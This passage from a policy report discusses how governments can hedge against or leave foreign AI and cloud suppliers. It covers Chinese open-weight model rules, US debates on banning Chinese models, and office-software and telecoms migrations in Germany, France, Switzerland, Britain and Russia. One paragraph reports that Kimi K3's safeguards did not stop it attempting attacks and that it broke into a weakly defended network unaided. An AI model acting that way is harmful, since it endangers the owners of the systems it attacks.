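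The draft is milder than that contrast suggests. It would exclude models that developers have already published, keep most AI technologies freely exportable, and simplify licences for open-source releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they needed to release models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models if it wanted to. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the final text may differ.

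Chinese policy has for some time favored both openness and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech both for openness and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has yet to decide how to balance the two.

Companies have begun to restrict their own releases. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and will offer them separately to approved research institutions in China. DeepSeek has set stricter safety conditions for releasing its most advanced models. A foreign ministry could therefore receive each new public version and still fall further behind, because those versions would lack the abilities its cyber team most wants.

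Washington also has some influence over how good the next Chinese model will be. Chinese laboratories still train their leading models largely on recent Nvidia chips in other countries, according to Asia Society. The November rule requires licences for data centres that give Chinese companies significant access to such chips. BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions by renting. If it works, it will slow the development of models that many governments regard as their fallback if Washington restricts access to American ones.

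Copying may also link open models to American ones. A White House official said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, which means training on their answers, though Nvidia's chief executive disagrees (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Zhou reports that Anthropic has since introduced defences that it says cut the reasoning outsiders can extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation contributed much to Chinese progress, open models may improve more slowly from now on.

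Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating Huawei's approach to telecoms, with free weights leading customers to the paid products around them. A ministry avoids most of this dependence by running the model on its own machines with software that also runs other models. It should also keep at least one capable model from outside China, such as Beam or one of Mistral's. Storing an extra model costs almost nothing, though each one needs its own tests.

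### The dispute over limits on Chinese models

By mid-October 2026 the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, but it had come close to other measures. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Kimi K3 revived the debate a month later. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials then considered using regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright.

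Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that a White House framework on advanced models includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, but that a separate negotiation over Chinese open models was still under way.

Congress has concentrated on government use of Chinese models. Zhou describes a House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would bar federal agencies from buying these models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon ban models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and any model substantially derived from theirs. Neither bill had become law when he wrote.

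Supporters of limits can point to the July assessment, in which Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and it was able to break into a small, weakly defended network by itself. Anyone who has the weights can also train away the remaining safeguards. Those who believe the distillation charge add that open access to the American market rewards companies for copying. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for limits in Washington in July, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, though both sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

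Opponents reply that a ban would mostly restrict people who choose to comply. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, explains that downloadable weights make a ban almost impossible to enforce, and reports that critics fear it would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The companies' interests also matter in weighing this argument, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs an open model.

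Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every model, whatever its nationality, to pass safety tests before it can enter the market. This would not recover weights that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so controls work only at certain chokepoints.

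The most useful proposal for a dependent state comes from the Little Tech Association, which wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It would allow stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary's companies operate remotely, but would not restrict public weights run domestically unless the foreign developer keeps control or can see the data. Who controls a model and can see its data is a much better guide to risk than the developer's nationality. A strict rule for classified systems is still easy to defend, because hidden flaws there could do great harm and the Pentagon has other suppliers.

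None of the American measures would affect a model running on a foreign government ministry's own machines, so CEPA's claim holds for a stored copy. They could still affect the ministry through its suppliers. An American cloud company might stop hosting the model, and a contractor that also works for the Pentagon might remove every model derived from it from its products to keep its Pentagon contracts. A ministry can prepare by listing the base model behind each product it uses and by running its fallback and supporting tools without an American host.

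## Moving off a foreign supplier

A fallback keeps essential work going for weeks or months. A government that decides not to return to its old supplier has to move everything else, which can take years. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced in 2021 that it would leave Microsoft's office software and has not yet finished. France promised in 2020 to take its national health data off Microsoft's cloud and will finish the first stage around the end of 2026.

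### The order of the work

The table sets out five steps for the invented ministry with 25 services, which expects to spend 60 million on leaving.

| Step | What the ministry does | Question to settle before going on | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze new dependence | Refuses new features that work only at the old supplier and signs short renewals | Does every service have an owner and a destination? | Exceptions pile up, and departments keep starting services on the old system |
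| Move data and identity | Copies all records and staff accounts to the new system | Can staff log in and find complete records with the old system disconnected? | Slow searches, missing records, accounts that open the wrong files |
| Run both systems | Sends the same work to both and compares the results | Has the new system passed its tests during a busy period? | Two versions of one record, or no end date |
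| Move users | Moves one office at a time | Can people finish their normal work? | Missing functions with no delivery date, staff returning to the old tool |
| End the old contract | Blocks the old supplier's connections, then gives notice | Has everything worked for a month without the old supplier? | Specialist programs that still need it, a missed notice date |

Freezing further dependence on a supplier costs little, but governments often skip it. Switzerland's federal administration finished installing Microsoft 365 at about 54,000 workplaces in December 2025, according to Računalniške novice. Nine months later it announced that about 3,000 employees would get openDesk, a German open-source office suite, by the end of 2027. ITPro's *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial* reports that openDesk will run alongside Microsoft 365 for staff with critical tasks, and that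 the trial should show what a wider move would cost. Netzwoche's *Bund testet Open-Source-Alternative zu Microsoft 365* (2026) calls a complete replacement uncertain. The trial covers about 6 per cent of workplaces and is closer to a fallback than a migration. Staff at the other 94 per cent keep creating documents and forming habits that a later move would have to deal with.

Moving data can fail because of its volume. Schleswig-Holstein had this problem when it replaced Microsoft's mail and calendar system with Open-Xchange, an open-source product. Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), a letter from the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, to three parliamentary committees, describes the problem. The state chose to carry over every old appointment so that staff would not have to sort them. By mid-September 2025 it had moved more than 29,000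 mail accounts and over 9 million calendar entries, many with documents attached. The supplier and the state's data centre had designed the database from experience with similar moves, but it could not handle the load, and planning a meeting at times took unacceptably long.

Engineers rearranged the database over four evenings, and the state postponed the next moves, including the police's. Email kept working because it ran on a separate component. A trial with a tenth of the calendar entries would probably have missed the problem, so a ministry should load all its real data before it moves any users. It should also consider whether it needs all that data. Archiving appointments older than two years would have made the database much smaller but caused some inconvenience.

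Schleswig-Holstein moved its mail before its identity system, which differs from the order in the table. The timetable in Schleswig-Holstein (2024) set a finishing date of September 2025 for mail but no date for replacing Microsoft's directory, the system that holds staff accounts. That directory can run on the state's own machines, so an order from abroad would not stop it at once, but the state still needs Microsoft's security updates for it. A ministry whose staff log in through a foreign cloud has more reason to move identity early.

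Running both systems costs the hypothetical ministry about 3.3 million a month, so a three-month delay adds 10 million. The ministry needs to set a date after which nobody may add records to the old system. Moving an AI service also takes time because its document search has to be rebuilt. The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to each passage of text. Different embedding models produce different numbers, so a tax office that switches embedding models has to process all its guidance again.

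A ministry can't learn much about whether staff can work by counting installations. heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports that almost 80 per cent of Schleswig-Holstein's workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, an open-source alternative to Microsoft Office. An opposition member of parliament replied that far fewer than 80 per cent of employees could work with it properly. One reason is that some replacement software lacks functions staff need. In Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive* (2025), a member of another opposition party says the government had known since December 2024 about functions missing from the replacement for Microsoft's note-taking program, and often had no date for fixing them. The minister had declared the migration complete a month before.

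ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) gives a later reading: 49 per cent of the state's employees rated the switch positively a year after the mail system changed. That is tolerable for software that people did not choose, though it leaves half the staff neutral or unhappy. A city considering the same move found gaps too. Stadt Zürich's *Evaluierung von «openDesk» als Second-Source-Lösung für Microsoft 365* (2026) tested openDesk as a second source, and heise's *Digital Sovereignty* reports that it covers much of normal office life but lacks important functions.

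The expiry date of an existing contract can set the pace of a move. Schleswig-Holstein's Microsoft Office licences expired in October 2025, and the state wanted to renew as few as possible. c't (2025), a German computer magazine, reports that the target was to move 70 per cent of workplaces by then. An expiry date adds urgency, but it can also push staff onto software that is not ready. A fifth of workplaces still needed Microsoft because specialist programs depended on Word or Excel. Telephony will take until 2029 at the latest, since the state is letting existing contracts run out. A ministry should therefore expect to pay the old supplier for some time after announcing its departure, and should negotiate terms for the remaining licences and services before it loses its status as a large customer.

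### What leaving Microsoft costs per employee

Published costs for leaving Microsoft vary more than tenfold. Schleswig-Holstein's digital ministry says the state will save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and similar amounts in later years. It says the one-time investment of €9 million will pay for itself in less than a year. That investment is about €300 for each of almost 30,000 workplaces.

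For an October 2026 study commissioned by the Swiss public body Digitale Verwaltung Schweiz, the consultancy Eraneos interviewed officials at two administrations and sent a shorter questionnaire to five more. Netzwoche's *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen* (2026) reports a one-off replacement cost of seven to eight times the yearly Microsoft 365 budget. That is 25–30 million francs for an administration with 6,000 staff, or roughly 4,200 to 5,000 per employee, and at least 9 million for one with 1,500 staff, or at least 6,000 per employee. According to the study, a complete replacement at short notice is unrealistic unless politicians accept higher costs, more staff and missing functions. The study makes no recommendation on whether to switch.

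The German figure covers one year of a project the state began planning in 2021, and it probably leaves out the hours employees spent learning new programs. The Swiss figure is an untested forecast. If Schleswig-Holstein had paid the lowest Swiss price per head, its total would be about 125 million, and the licence savings would take more than eight years to cover it. The true cost probably lies between the two. The whole project is unlikely to pay for itself in less than a year, though the money spent in 2026 may.

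If leaving a supplier costs seven to eight times the yearly bill and the alternative costs the same to run, the supplier could raise its price by 140 to 160 per cent before leaving paid off over five years. The limit for the invented ministry was 30 per cent. The difference makes sense, because every employee uses office software, while only 400 technical staff have to learn the ministry's new cloud. A ministry whose whole staff uses an AI assistant should include their time in the cost of switching. If 10,000 people each lose two working days at 400 a day, that adds 8 million.

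### Seven exits compared

Countries have moved off foreign suppliers under different circumstances. The German and French governments chose to leave, the British and US governments ordered telecoms companies to remove equipment, and suppliers withdrew from Russia.

| Exit | Scale and reason | Planned and actual time | Budget and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | Almost 30,000 workplaces; independence and licence fees | Mail by September 2025, done in early October; Linux by the end of 2026, barely begun that September | €9 million for 2026; €15 million a year saved in licences | Mail and most office software moved |
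| Munich | About 15,000 computers; end of support for an old Windows version, independence | Planned for about 2009, finished in 2013 | €23 million by the city's count; about €50 million approved in 2017 to go back | Completed, then reversed |
| French health data platform | National health records; exposure to US law | Promised for 2022 at the latest; first stage due at the end of 2026 or in early 2027 | No total known | New host chosen in April 2026 |
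| French video meetings | 200,000 officials at first, then all state services; security and fees | Announced in January 2026 for completion by 2027 | Expected saving of €1 million a year per 100,000 users | About 40,000 regular users at the announcement |
| Huawei in UK 5G networks | All mobile operators; national security | Ordered in 2020 for the end of 2027 | Up to £2 billion by the government's estimate | Under way, after one missed interim deadline |
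| Huawei and ZTE in US networks | Small, mostly rural carriers; national security | One year per carrier, with many extensions | $1.9 billion at first, against costs of $4.98 billion | Congress filled the gap in December 2024 |
| Western software in Russia | State bodies and critical industries; suppliers left and sanctions followed | Ordered in 2022 for January 2025; many operators ran past the date | No reliable total | Partial replacement; old programs still in use |

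Schleswig-Holstein's mail system came closest to its planned date. *So viele der Beschäftigten sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) dates the switch to early October 2025, days after the target. Replacing Windows is going more slowly. Neowin's *25,000 German state computers will bid goodbye to Windows* gave the end of 2026 as the goal for the state's computers. In September 2026 the state chancellery, which is leading the way, had moved just over 200 people to Linux, according to heise online (2026). The mail project had one replacement product, a contractor who specialised in moving mailboxes and a licence about to expire, while replacing Windows affects every specialist program the state owns.

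Munich finished moving nearly 15,000 computers to its own version of Linux, then decided to go back. In 2012 the city calculated that staying with Microsoft would have cost about €34 million. Staff complained about slow fixes and documents that did not open properly, but a consultants' report in 2016 traced many of the problems to the city's scattered IT departments rather than to Linux. A new mayor had little sympathy for the project, and in 2017 the council voted to return to Windows. Critics pointed out that Microsoft had just moved its German headquarters into the city, though nobody has shown that this changed any votes. In 2020 a later coalition promised to favour open source again.

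Munich's experience suggests that a ministry should budget as carefully for support after the move as for the move itself. Because the old product is still on sale, people can use any unresolved complaint to argue for going back to it.

The French health data platform, which brings together health records for research, made a different mistake and spent years without a decision on moving to another supplier. A later study by the platform, published under its former name, Health Data Hub (2024), lists the reasons for choosing Microsoft's cloud in 2019: the service was mature and certified, it covered the platform's needs, and an existing contract allowed a quick start. In 2020 the health minister promised a new solution, preferably European, within 18 months. A member of parliament later complained in a written question to the Assemblée nationale that nothing had come of the promise, and that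 in December 2023 the data protection authority had accepted Microsoft as host for health insurance data.

Parliament then made sovereign hosting a legal duty in May 2024. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the decree needed to apply that law was more than a year overdue. An expert mission had just found that a direct move was technically feasible, but the decision lay with three ministers who each carried part of the risk, and none could act alone. In April the platform announced that it had chosen the French cloud company Scaleway. It said it had planned for a change of host since 2019 (Plateforme des données de santé, 2026), but this technical preparation did not help while nobody had both the authority and a reason to use it.

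Tran uses "retained option value" for an alternative that remains technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. In the French case, moving was technically feasible before it was organisationally feasible, although European clouds may also have improved in the meantime. A ministry can avoid a similar delay by naming one person to decide and setting a date on which that person must either order the move or explain in public why not.

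In the telecoms cases, governments ordered the change and network operators had to carry it out. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion for small carriers to remove equipment made by Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. The carriers' approved costs came to $4.98 billion, so each could recover only about two-fifths of its bill. Some delayed the work, and the regulator warned that some rural networks might close. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion four years after the first payment. Britain gave its operators more than seven years to comply, and ministers expected the ban to delay 5G by two or three years in total. The longer deadline let operators replace some equipment when it was due for renewal anyway, which is the cheapest time to do it.

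### When someone else sets the date

A planned exit gives a government time, a cooperative supplier and a working old system to fall back on, all of which may be missing in a forced exit.

Russia's experience after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the largest example. Microsoft, SAP, Oracle and others stopped new sales in March 2022. Programs already installed on Russian machines kept running, and many organisations used them without support or bought supplies through third countries. But in early 2024, after new European sanctions on business software, Microsoft told Russian business customers that it would suspend their cloud products. Russian organisations had about two years to move off rented software, and much longer to replace software they held. A ministry that rents its AI would be in the same position as the cloud customers, with no assurance of getting two years to move.

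Hoeijmakers (2025) recounts in *The Real Cost of Leaving Microsoft 365* that the International Criminal Court decided to leave Microsoft 365 for openDesk after American sanctions disrupted its prosecutor's email. The court could still plan the move because its suppliers had not stopped serving it as a whole, which is why a partial cut-off is a good time to start a full migration.

A short deadline reverses the order of the work. The ministry first moves users of essential services to the fallback, then restores data from its latest copy and rebuilds the identity system under pressure. It tests on live cases, so staff have to check a large sample of the results. The direct bill can be lower. The invented ministry would save the 20 million for parallel running and the 2 million in penalties, and pay 38 million instead of 60. But if the benefits office had no fallback, a loss of 2 million a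 day would cancel that saving in 11 days.

If the supplier will not help with the move, the ministry must do without the supplier's knowledge of the old system. It then has to rely on the copies of data and settings it collected during the contract, and on staff who have practised rebuilding a service from them.

Retaliation can hurt people who had no part in the decision. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020. The following summer, the Swedish company Ericsson won about 2 per cent of the work in a large Chinese tender, down from about 11 per cent a year earlier. Beijing never announced a punishment, but the timing and size of the fall make it likely that this was one. If the ministry in our example sees a 10 per cent chance that its exit will bring a tariff costing the country 500 million, the expected cost is 50 million, nearly as much as the exit itself. That cost would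 not come out of the ministry's own budget, so the trade ministry needs to see the estimate.

A gradual move gives a supplier state less to react to. Schleswig-Holstein split its exit into separate projects with ordinary reasons, such as expiring licences, and nobody in Washington appears to have objected. By contrast, when France publicly promised to replace Palantir, the company replied the same day.

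If many states left at once, they would compete for the same alternatives, and there are already signs of this. Airbus decided in July 2026 to move 70 critical applications from AWS to Scaleway (Stanciuc 2026, *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*), three months after the French health platform chose the same company. Open-Xchange supplies Schleswig-Holstein's mail and is also part of openDesk and of La Suite, the French government's office tools. taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026) reports that the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans to move over 50,000 employees to open-source systems together with a neighbour, and It's FOSS's *Hurray! This German State Decides to Save €15 Million Each Year* names Denmark's digital ministry as another example.

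Sharing a supplier has advantages. When Schleswig-Holstein's database failed, its government pressed for a permanent fix in the software, which will reach every other customer. Open source also allows a second company to run the same program if the first has no capacity. The supply of engineers is harder to expand. The hypothetical ministry needs 35,000 days of work on code and integrations. If domestic contractors can supply 70,000 days a year, one ministry would finish in six months, but five such ministries starting together would need two and a half years. A government can shorten that queue by ranking its services before a crisis and moving a few of them while engineers are still available.

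### Has any government replaced its AI?

No dependent state appears to have fully replaced a foreign AI model or AI cloud in an important public service. The nearest case is France's health data platform, the Plateforme des données de santé. Its annual report describes a gradual move off Microsoft's cloud during 2026 and links it to the national strategy for AI and health data. Notes on a May meeting of the platform put the first stage, moving the main database, at the end of 2026 or early 2027. The tools researchers use to analyse the data, which are the part most like an AI service, would follow.

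Bans on DeepSeek are other possible examples of moving off a foreign supplier. Australia ordered its removal from government devices in February 2025, and several other governments took similar steps. These removals were quick because few services had been built on the model, which supports the idea that the size of the installed base matters more than the product's nationality. The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude is a larger case, but the Pentagon could turn to other domestic suppliers. Schleswig-Holstein's programme also includes AI assistance, according to The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*, but this appears to be an additional service, so it gives no evidence about the cost of replacing one.

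Most of the evidence relevant to leaving an AI stack comes from migrations of office software and telecoms equipment. Some lessons probably carry over because they don't depend on what the software does. Identity systems and specialist programs are the last to move, official budgets leave out staff time, and a migration can fail because nobody makes a decision, even when the technology works.

Other features do not transfer well:

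- Word processors and telephone masts keep working when the maker leaves, while a rented model stops at once. Exit from rented AI can therefore be much more urgent than these cases suggest.
- A model behind a standard interface has no macros, and most of its users never see it. Changing it should be far cheaper per employee than changing an office suite.
- Mobile networks follow international standards that let different makers' equipment work together. Agents built around one model's habits have nothing comparable.
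- LibreOffice in 2026 competes with a product that changes slowly. A ministry that takes three years to leave an AI supplier may find that both the old model and its chosen replacement are several generations out of date.

Replacing a foreign chip supplier has no good precedent. The closest is replacing Huawei's network equipment, but Ericsson and Nokia could supply substitutes of similar quality. For the most advanced AI chips, the alternatives to Nvidia are much weaker.

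### Whether AI makes leaving cheaper

Companies have published some measured results for AI tools that rewrite programs, all from their own code.

| Company | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 39 similar changes to number formats across a very large code base, by three developers in a year | AI wrote about three-quarters of the code changes; developers estimated that it halved the time |
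| Airbnb, 2025 | Almost 3,500 test files moved from one testing toolkit to another | Six weeks, against an estimate of a year and a half by hand |
| Amazon, 2024 | Upgrading applications to a newer version of the Java language | A few hours per application, against about 50 working days |

The savings are based on the companies' own estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, and Google and Amazon sell coding tools. The tasks also suited AI unusually well, because each repeated the same change many times in code the company owned, with automatic tests to show whether the result worked. A 15-year-old benefits system may have no such tests, and the people who understood its rules may have retired. But today's models are much stronger than the ones used, so the saving on suitable code is probably larger now.

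Schleswig-Holstein's remaining Microsoft workplaces look like a good target for coding agents. They still need Microsoft because specialist programs depend on Word or Excel, and an agent can rewrite those connections and test them against old documents. The state's other problems, an overloaded database and staff who had to learn new habits, had little to do with writing code. Munich's problems came from its organisation and politics.

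Even if AI did all the work on code and integrations for free, the hypothetical ministry would still pay 39 of its 60 million. Faster coding could also shorten the period when the ministry pays two suppliers. Cutting that period from six months to three would reduce the total from 39 million to 29 million, but tests and security approvals, which depend on people, would have to speed up too. In a first trial with a small service, the ministry can give the coding to an agent and record the hours its staff spend on specification, checking and repair.

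Governments can also depend on foreign suppliers for the coding agents they use to migrate. Schieferdecker argues that control over the tools that make software becomes strategically important as AI takes over software development. The strongest coding agents are American, so a government forced off an American cloud could, on the same day, lose the agent it had planned to use for the move. It should therefore keep an open-weight coding model among its stored copies and test it on the same small service to learn how much slower the work would be.
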